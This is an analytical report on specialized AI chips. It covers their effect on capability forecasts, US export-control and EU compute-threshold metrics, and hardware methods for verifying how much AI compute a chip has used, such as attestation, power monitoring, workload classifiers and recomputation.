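**Larger training runs** are the channel that early forecasts emphasized. They need chips that can train models, communicate quickly in large groups and handle changes in model design, which favours GPUs and TPUs over narrower chips. Specialization could help indirectly if inference moved to other chips, leaving more GPUs for training. If the company in the 2026 column spent all its savings from tenfold cheaper inference on training runs, it could make them 2.2 times as large.

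### Do algorithms matter more than chips?

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests a weaker link between progress and the size of training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records.

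That is a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size. Dean estimated that Anthropic had access to about 360,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. At 40% utilization, those chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. Anthropic has therefore been using most of its compute for things other than final training runs.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, at least 40 times as much as most of the 2026 Claude models used. Yet overall progress has been closer to the scenario, at about 75% of the predicted pace according to a July 2026 update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). This suggests that developers found other ways to make up for much smaller training runs.

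Reinforcement learning has contributed to AI progress. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Because reinforcement learning depends heavily on generating text, this kind of progress may benefit more from fast inference chips than pretraining did.

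None of this makes hardware unimportant, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling research compute while keeping the same researchers would make software progress 37% faster. A one-off hardware gain would therefore increase effective compute immediately and speed up algorithmic progress afterwards. For a milestone two years away, with compute growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improving sixfold, the basic formula gives a saving of about three months for chips that are twice as good. Including the faster software progress raises this to between six and seven months. The real saving would probably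 be somewhat lower, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find.

Tadepalli uses the model to question METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share falls below 50% if Anthropic also gave its more productive researchers proportionally more compute. The exact exponents are uncertain, but if research compute explains much of the recent acceleration, better chips could speed up AI by making experiments cheaper, even while final training runs stay small.

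### Can one trend line describe different kinds of chip?

Extending a single trend in FLOP/s worked reasonably well while nearly all AI ran on GPUs and similar chips, but it works less well as designs diverge. An analyst who tracked HBM bandwidth, for instance, would record zero for a Groq chip, which has very fast memory but no HBM. Peak FLOP/s also doesn't capture gains in utilization.

Forecasts of electricity use have a similar weakness. Dean used the efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs to forecast that AI would need about 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027. If a much more efficient design replaced those GPUs, developers could do far more computation with the same power than the forecast implies.

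Forecasters could instead consider each type of chip separately and identify what limits it. For GPUs the main limit may be low utilization, for Groq the number of chips that a large model needs, and for Cerebras the number of wafer-sized chips that TSMC can make. Forecasters would then estimate when engineers might remove each limit and how much compute that would add. This could reveal a coming jump that a smooth trend line would miss.

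Separate forecasts, though, need more assumptions and have less data behind them. Most of the new designs have gone through only one or two generations, and many of their performance figures come from the manufacturer. An industry-wide trend in performance per dollar also partly adjusts by itself, because buyers choose new designs that are better value and the average rises. It doesn't adjust when the performance measure leaves out what makes a new chip better. For example, a chip that generates text ten times faster with the same peak FLOP/s would leave the trend unchanged.

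The choice of method probably makes little difference before 2028. GPUs are likely to remain dominant until then, and Dean's forecast gave new inference chips only a small share of total compute even in a scenario with very fast progress. The risk of missing a jump in performance grows over longer periods. A forecaster who counted only peak FLOP/s could overlook a tenfold improvement in text generation, which would bring timelines forward by roughly three to five months assuming the 2026 division of compute, or more if it also sped up research.

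## Can rules measure compute fairly when chips differ?

Rules that score chips by peak arithmetic speed work reasonably well for training but underrate chips that are good at generating text. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had 15% of the H100's score under US export rules, yet could generate text for a single user about 20% faster than the H100. Rules can also limit the total operations used to train a model, but an outsider who estimates that total from the hardware can easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

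### How total processing performance works

US export rules score chips by total processing performance (TPP). The US Commerce Department gives the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because data sheets count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the rule uses the longer one, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs counts as a 16-bit chip. Speeds that depend on sparsity don't count. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score applies.

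| Chip | Format | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 16-bit | 148 | 2,368 |
| | 8-bit | 296 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| | 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| | 4-bit | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Each chip doubles its speed when the number of bits halves, so its TPP stays the same. A rule that doesn't adjust for the number of bits goes out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 US executive order that required cloud companies to report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s would have reached that threshold with 16-bit arithmetic, but 10,000 B200s reach it with 4-bit arithmetic. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

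The adjustment counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which is too low for a developer whose model works just as well in 4 bits. The B200's TPP is only 2.5 times the H100's, but a developer who moves a model from 8 bits on an H100 to 4 bits on a B200 gets five times as many operations per second.

### The H20 and the limits around it

The first US limits on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to sell a chip to China only if it exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

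A year later, the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and began restricting chips that exceeded either the existing limit on total processing performance (TPP) or a limit on performance density, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The density limit makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a large chip into several small ones, since each piece has a lower TPP but the same density.

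The Bureau of Industry and Security text of 2025 sets these limits for data-centre chips:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most restricted | 4,800 or more | Any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less restricted | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia's H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. Its processor measures about 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9, about 9% below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed to stay under both limits but gave it faster memory than the H100.

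Generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 lost much less in that job than its TPP suggests. These ceilings are for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with conversations of 1,000 tokens:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Writing for one user (tokens per second) | 48 | 57 |
| Writing for 60 users (tokens per second, total) | 2,500 | 2,100 |
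| Reading prompts (tokens per second) | 14,100 | 2,100 |

The H20 processes prompts almost seven times slower, which matches the gap in total processing performance (TPP). But it generates text faster until about 50 people use it at once, so it could also help with reinforcement learning, much of which is text generation. Google's TPU 8t similarly has a higher TPP than its TPU 8i, but the 8i generates text faster for 100 users.

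Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 with a new licence requirement. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so the government had begun to consider how fast a chip moves data as well as how fast it calculates.

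The rules already covered fast memory sold separately. They restrict HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, but not HBM packaged with a chip whose main job is processing, so they didn't cover the H20's memory.

### The limits in late 2026

In January 2026, the US government loosened its policy on chip exports to China but added an explicit memory test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM. Exporters still need a licence, and their sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its US sales.

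The limits are just above the specifications of particular products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives Nvidia's H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B200 is far over the TPP limit.

The memory test counts only connections to DRAM chips, so it leaves out SRAM built into the processor. Groq's latest chip can move 150,000 GB per second from its SRAM, 23 times the limit for DRAM. That bandwidth is the chip's main advantage for inference, but it doesn't count toward the memory limit. The chip still has to meet the TPP limit.

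A rule for chip factories has a similar gap. Factories often can't check a chip's performance, so the 2025 text also lets some of them show that a chip is unrestricted by estimating how many transistors it has. The usual limit is 30 billion. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The higher limits make sense for ordinary processors, but they also apply to some of the fastest inference chips, which have no HBM.

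The newest limit applies to whole data centres. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Operators have to add together linked sites that share resources (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

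Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, 758 H200s, or 300 B200s, but the H200s have 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, so whether it applies depends on what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have used total TPP to limit how much computing power many countries could import. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and never enforced it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

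### Counting the operations used in training

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold based on the total computation used to train a model. If training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", and its developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. This treats different chips more evenly than TPP does, since a given training run takes roughly the same number of operations on a GPU as on a TPU, but that number is hard to find out.

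The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate it. A developer can work from the model, using about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, or from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × running time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The guidelines allow an error of 30%. Developers can measure their own utilization, but an outsider usually has to assume a figure. A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format.

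Reflection's Beam model shows how much those assumptions matter. The run's peak capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP works out to about 2.2 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which fits 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Only about 14% of that capacity went into useful progress.

| Method | Estimated FLOP | Above the EU limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak, 14% utilization | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
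| Hardware, 16-bit peak, 40% utilization | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes, just |
| Hardware, 8-bit peak, 40% utilization | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

With accurate inputs, the two methods agree to within about 10%. An inspector who knew only the number of GPUs and the running time, and assumed a typical 40% utilization, would have wrongly placed the run above the limit. If the inspector had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, the estimate would have been six times too high.

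Number formats also make US and EU limits hard to compare, because a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one towards the EU total but only a quarter as much towards TPP. At 40% utilization, a data centre with 12 million TPP would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP in 16 bits, but about three months in 4 bits.

Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report their own compute and has no independent technical way to check the figures. The compute threshold is also fixed unless the Commission changes it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly, but that threshold would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable.

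### Where H100-equivalents mislead

Analysts who track the world's supply of AI chips need a common unit too. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare peak arithmetic speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

The comparison has to use the same number format for both chips, or a B200 could count as five H100s instead of 2.5.

The million H20s shipped in 2024 equal about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. The choice of unit changes the count eightfold, far more than the usual uncertainty about sales. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, about 15% below Nvidia's own figure of 3 million. Epoch AI also groups H100s with H200s because Nvidia doesn't report them separately. This barely affects estimates of arithmetic speed, but it makes estimates of memory less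 precise.

A chip with a model built into it has no single H100-equivalent. Taalas's HC1 does roughly 270 trillion operations per second at its reported speed of 17,000 tokens per second, which is 0.14 of an H100's 8-bit peak. An H100 could produce at most about 420 tokens per second for one user on the same model, so the HC1 matches about 40 H100s on that job. It can't do training or run any other model, so it counts as zero H100s for those uses.

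Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed would cause the opposite error, overcounting some chips. A single Groq 3 chip would count as about 45 H100s, although it is useful only as part of a large group.

These chips barely affect Epoch AI's totals for now, because its sales data covers the main chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, but does not include Groq, Cerebras, Taalas or Etched. If those four companies grow, the totals will omit their chips, whatever unit is used to measure compute.

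### What better measures would cost

Regulators could set limits on memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as well as TPP. Collecting the data would take little extra work, since applicants under the January 2026 policy already have to report all of these except on-chip memory. Deciding how to combine the limits is harder. If restrictions apply only to chips that exceed every limit, a chipmaker can avoid them by reducing one feature and keeping the rest, as Nvidia did with the H800. If exceeding any one limit is enough, the rule will restrict more chips that pose little risk.

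A rule that included on-chip memory would have to define it carefully. Every GPU has small, very fast memories next to its arithmetic units, and counting their bandwidth would put ordinary GPUs over any limit low enough to cover Groq's chips. A regulator would have to count only memory that can hold a model's weights, and companies would argue about what qualifies.

Narrow limits can also single out particular products. One part of a 25% US chip tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth within a set range, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. The H200 falls within the TPP range, but the much faster B200 does not.

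A laboratory could benchmark each chip by running standard AI models on it and recording the speed. The US government already requires independent laboratories to test samples from every shipment under the January 2026 policy, but only to confirm the specifications in the licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 extra applications a year and 28 extra hours of paperwork, but its estimate doesn't include the cost of the tests.

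Benchmarks would capture the H20's strength at generating text, but their results depend on software. Better software kept speeding up Nvidia's A100 after its launch, so a chip could score below the limit before export and above it a year later. A manufacturer that wanted a low score could also supply poor software for the test. Theoretical peaks avoid both problems. An HC1 couldn't run a standard benchmark unless the benchmark used the model built into its circuits.

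Regulators could instead write separate rules for each chip design, estimating useful performance differently for GPUs, SRAM-based chips and chips with built-in models. At present, the same TPP test applies to all of them.

Export controls have used a simple version of this before. In the early 2000s, the US government scored computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) had to raise one limit for general-purpose processors from 6,500 to 12,000 as ordinary chips improved. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula multiplies a processor's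 peak 64-bit speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which were common in supercomputers of the time, and by 0.3 for all others.

Similar weights for AI chips would need to vary by task, because an H20 is worth 0.15 H100s for reading prompts but 1.2 for writing responses to one user. Regulators would need engineers who could set the weights, access to confidential performance data and a way to update the weights for each chip generation. They would also have to decide how to score mixed systems, such as Nvidia's pairing of Groq chips with GPUs, because separate weights for each chip would not count any performance gained by combining them.

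## How can a chip prove what it has computed, and does its design matter?

Some AI chips can prove what kind of chip they are and what software they started with, but none can yet give outsiders reliable proof of how much work it has done. Inspectors would have to combine the chip's own evidence with outside measurements and reruns of some of the work. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on Nvidia GPUs, and checking a new chip design often requires new equipment or reference data. More productive chips also make violations harder to find through random checks, because a violator needs fewer of them.

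### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a device prove its identity and starting software to someone who doesn't trust its owner. Nvidia's H100 has the necessary parts, as Ansari describes. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a secret key in the chip. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with a matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It also records a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it loads. Engineers call this recording "measured boot".
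3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a reply that contains this number and the recorded hashes.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply. A valid reply therefore shows that the holder of a genuine chip's key answered just now and that the chip started with the listed software.

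An attestation reply doesn't show how much work the chip did afterwards. The hashes would be the same whether an approved training program ran for an hour or a month. *WarpGuard* (2026), which develops a way to monitor GPU programs while they run, notes that checking a program when it loads gives only limited guarantees about what it does later. Attestation also doesn't rule out that the owner has other chips, and attackers with physical access to a device have broken it.

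Verifiers could learn more by controlling which programs run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the chip that protects code and data even from the owner. It could run only code that both sides had approved, and that code could record its own work. But large training runs need thousands of chips working together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that such protection did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this.

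Every chip could use the same five steps, but each design needs a protected key and a secure start-up process, and the verifier needs a list of approved software for it. Alpay and Alpay (2026) write in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented accelerators offer ordinary customers no attestation. They instead identify the type of chip by timing its memory. In Nvidia's B200, for example, crossing from one die to the other takes an extra 15.5 nanoseconds. A verifier would have to measure such timing differences again for every new design.

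### Finding a chip by signal delay

A verifier can limit where a chip could be by timing its signed reply to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed and rarely follow a straight line. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for where the circles overlap.

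The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. The test also locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The same servers could check chips of any design that have a protected key. Slow chips would give less precise results, since each millisecond a chip spends preparing its reply adds 150 km to the radius of the circle in which it could be located.

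### Counting operations on the chip

The cheapest way to measure a chip's work is to read the counters it already has. Ansari notes that the H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Engineers added these counters to help find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. The counts also have to be interpreted separately for each chip design. On Nvidia's GPUs, for example, one instruction can perform two operations or 128, so an instruction count is of little use without a breakdown by type.

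Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building usage limits into a chip's circuitry. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each operation a block performs uses up one unit of its allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip can no longer calculate correctly. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to a regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before increasing its allowance.

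The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks this leaves little room for the protections that payment cards use. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, ten thousand would use only 2.5% of the chip's total. Issuing licences could be a bigger burden. In Petrie's example, a million chips have a thousand blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, so the regulator would have to sign two billion licences a day.

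Chipmakers could reuse the block's design, as they already do with many other components. They would still have to choose which functions to control on each new chip and check that no calculation could bypass those functions. They couldn't add the block to chips they had already made.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes using a chip's existing security hardware to enforce an allowance measured in clock cycles. The work a chip does in a cycle varies enormously with its design and the number format, so a limit on cycles sets only an upper limit on FLOP. A regulator would need a different conversion for each chip and format.

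FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", would put the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record the work and sign claims about it. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the signing key. Many guarantee processors could combine their records into one claim, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

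The guarantee processor could be a shared, open-source design, but its software would have to interpret each chip's instructions. It could also slow the chip down. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of this slowdown, which would depend heavily on how the chips communicate. Suppose a group of chips has to exchange data 100 times for each token, and each exchange takes an extra microsecond. A system that writes 50 tokens per second for each user would slow by only 0.5%. The Groq rack described earlier takes about 290 microseconds per token, so it would lose about a quarter of its speed. Putting several chips in one enclosure would avoid some of these delays.

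A verifier can also test how busy a chip is without a meter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method in which the verifier sends a GPU large matrix multiplications and times its answers. Other work takes up some of the GPU's capacity, so the answers arrive later. The verifier can check an answer with little computation instead of repeating the whole multiplication. To interpret the timings, it needs to know how fast each type of chip should be.

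### Watching the network and the power supply

Inspectors can attach their own equipment instead of relying on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses network taps and analog sensors. Network taps copy the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power use. Some versions of both could work with existing chips, though the strongest network taps would need new hardware next to the chip.

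How much a tap reveals depends on the design. A tap could capture the traffic between the 140 or more Groq chips that a 70-billion-parameter model needs at 8 bits, but on Cerebras's hardware most of that communication would happen inside two wafers. Networks also use different connectors and protocols. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this variety of chips and networks as an open challenge.

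Inspectors could also limit traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside. If 128 H100s each wrote 2,500 tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, their combined output would be 1.3 megabytes per second. At that speed, a training run that had to send 140 GB of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model over the link would need 30 hours for each exchange. But Ansari cites research showing that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If that meant sending a hundredth of the data, each exchange would take 18 minutes.

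Power meters work with any chip, but converting energy into operations is difficult. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a meter could miss. In simplified form, the limit from energy is

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about declared work's energy + uncertainty about idle power's energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

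Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia's A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved, while a hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in 16 bits over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 116% is a theoretical limit, but in a real test the team hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

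Number formats cause much of the problem. When Kimpson and colleagues varied only the format, from 32-bit to 8-bit, energy per operation changed 13.5-fold. If the verifier knew that any hidden work used 16 bits, the worst case would fall from 116% to 66%. A chip that supported only 16-bit arithmetic would guarantee that hidden work used 16 bits. Newer GPUs that can also calculate in 4 bits probably make the problem worse.

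Rerunning the declared work on a similar chip to measure its energy would reduce the limit from 116% to 34%, provided the verifier also knew the clock speed. On another manufacturer's chip, the limit might be 54%. The lowest limit, 5.9%, required several more assumptions, including that the hidden work resembled particular AI calculations. Hidden work consisting only of multiplications by zero would use less energy but would be useless.

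### Telling training from other work

Workload classification is easier than counting operations because the verifier only has to recognize the type of work. Ansari reports that classifiers using data from a computing cluster at MIT, such as power use and network traffic, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested this approach against users who disguised their work, but several teams have since done so.

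*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training from other work using nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already report, including temperature, power and memory use. It was 98.2% accurate across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then designed ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The final version detected every disguise it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest new ones, which were designed using knowledge of how an earlier version worked.

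Even small error rates can produce many false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. If only 1% of the chips in a data centre were training models, 10,000 checks would produce about 99 correct alarms and 300 false ones. The method also needs measurements that the owner can't falsify, which current GPUs don't guarantee.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an H200. Their classifier was 97% accurate on AI models it hadn't seen. Training stood out because weight updates depend mainly on memory bandwidth, so the chip's power use briefly drops during them. When training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect, the detection rate was between 48% and 88%, but it rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect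 this drop. The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower. A chip with much faster memory might finish the update sooner and leave a weaker signal.

Another approach is to check whether the current supplied to a chip matches its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's supply current while it was idle, reading prompts and writing text, then flagged anything that looked different. The method detected all 188 periods of hidden training in the main test, with a typical delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the test used one small model on one GPU. The inspector also has to record every permitted kind of work on the owner's chip. If the owner includes some training in those recordings, the system can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

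Rahman and Tajdari offer some evidence that classifiers can work on chips missing from their training data. When they left out one type of GPU, the classifier still identified undisguised training runs on that type with more than 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on data from only one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. All nine types came from Nvidia, so the results may not extend to chips as different as TPUs or Groq's.

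### Running the work again

Recomputation gives the most direct evidence of what a chip did. For inference, a checker reruns some of the declared prompts through the declared model and compares the answers with the original ones. For training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The checker loads one copy, repeats the training up to the next copy, and compares the result with that copy. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster that both sides trust to keep the model secret.

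Checking a small sample of a training run can take little compute. Rerunning 1% of the training of Reflection's Beam model would take 64 of the same GPUs about 21 days, assuming the original run's average pace per GPU, including time lost to breakdowns. The original run took about as long on 6,144 GPUs.

Comparing the results is harder because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

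AI chips add thousands of products for each result. How they group those products affects rounding, so it can slightly change the result. The grouping depends on the chip, the software and often the number of requests the chip is processing at once. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, which then affects every later token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study that ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and number of simultaneous requests. Reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. Lower-precision number formats make this worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example where changing the order of addition affects a 16-bit result but not a 32-bit one.

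A checker could accept answers that are close enough, but Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that cheats could use this tolerance to hide information or extra computation. There are several ways to get an exact match:

- **Use the same chip and software.** *DiFR* (2025) explains that the checker can then demand identical results, as long as the software always adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling.
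- **Imitate the original chip.** Cankaya reproduced results exactly on different Nvidia GPUs by using software to copy the original rounding. The rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software the owner used.
- **Make all chips round alike.** *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gets identical results from different GPU designs by using only multiply-and-add operations that follow a common standard. Chips whose fastest circuits don't follow the standard would have to use slower ones.

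Imitating a new chip requires detailed knowledge of it, including how its matrix units round. Integer arithmetic would avoid this problem, because integers have the same sum in any order, as long as the sum fits in the available bits. The 8-bit integer arithmetic of Google's first TPU would therefore be easier to reproduce than the floating-point arithmetic of most modern chips.

Cryptographic proofs could replace some recomputation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test in which a checker verified a proof about part of a model's calculation in 46 seconds on a CPU, without seeing the model's weights. Running the model and producing the proof took 13.9 hours for a single inference. This is far too slow for routine use, though inspectors might use such proofs for a few important claims.

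### Readiness and dependence on chip design

In 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development (R&D), or speculative. The table lists the ratings for the methods discussed here, along with estimates of how much each method depends on the chip's design. Ansari didn't rate network taps separately.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Needed for each new design | Would predictable execution help? |
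|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term using commercial systems; R&D for use against states | Protected key, secure start-up and list of approved software | Very little |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software | Protected key and a way to sign replies | Slightly, if reply times vary less |
| On-chip metering | R&D | New circuits, or a new interpretation of existing counters | Yes, for predicting the work done per cycle |
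| FlexHEG | R&D | New connections and software, and possibly a new enclosure | Yes, for checking data as it passes |
| Network taps | Not rated | Suitable connectors and knowledge of the protocol | Yes, for predicting each message |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough checks; near-term for identifying AI | New energy measurements | Yes, if power use varies less |
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion | New recordings, at least for very different chips | Probably |
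| Recomputation of training | R&D | The same chip, or software that imitates it | Yes, for repeating the same order of additions |

Groq's chips are the clearest example of predictable execution, because a compiler schedules every step in advance. An inspector with the compiled program could know when each message should appear and in what order the chip will add numbers. Unexpected work would upset the schedule or use cycles that should be idle. A Groq chip's results may still differ from a GPU's, because the two may round differently. The power and classification tests described above all used Nvidia GPUs, so the advantage of predictable execution for verification remains a prediction.

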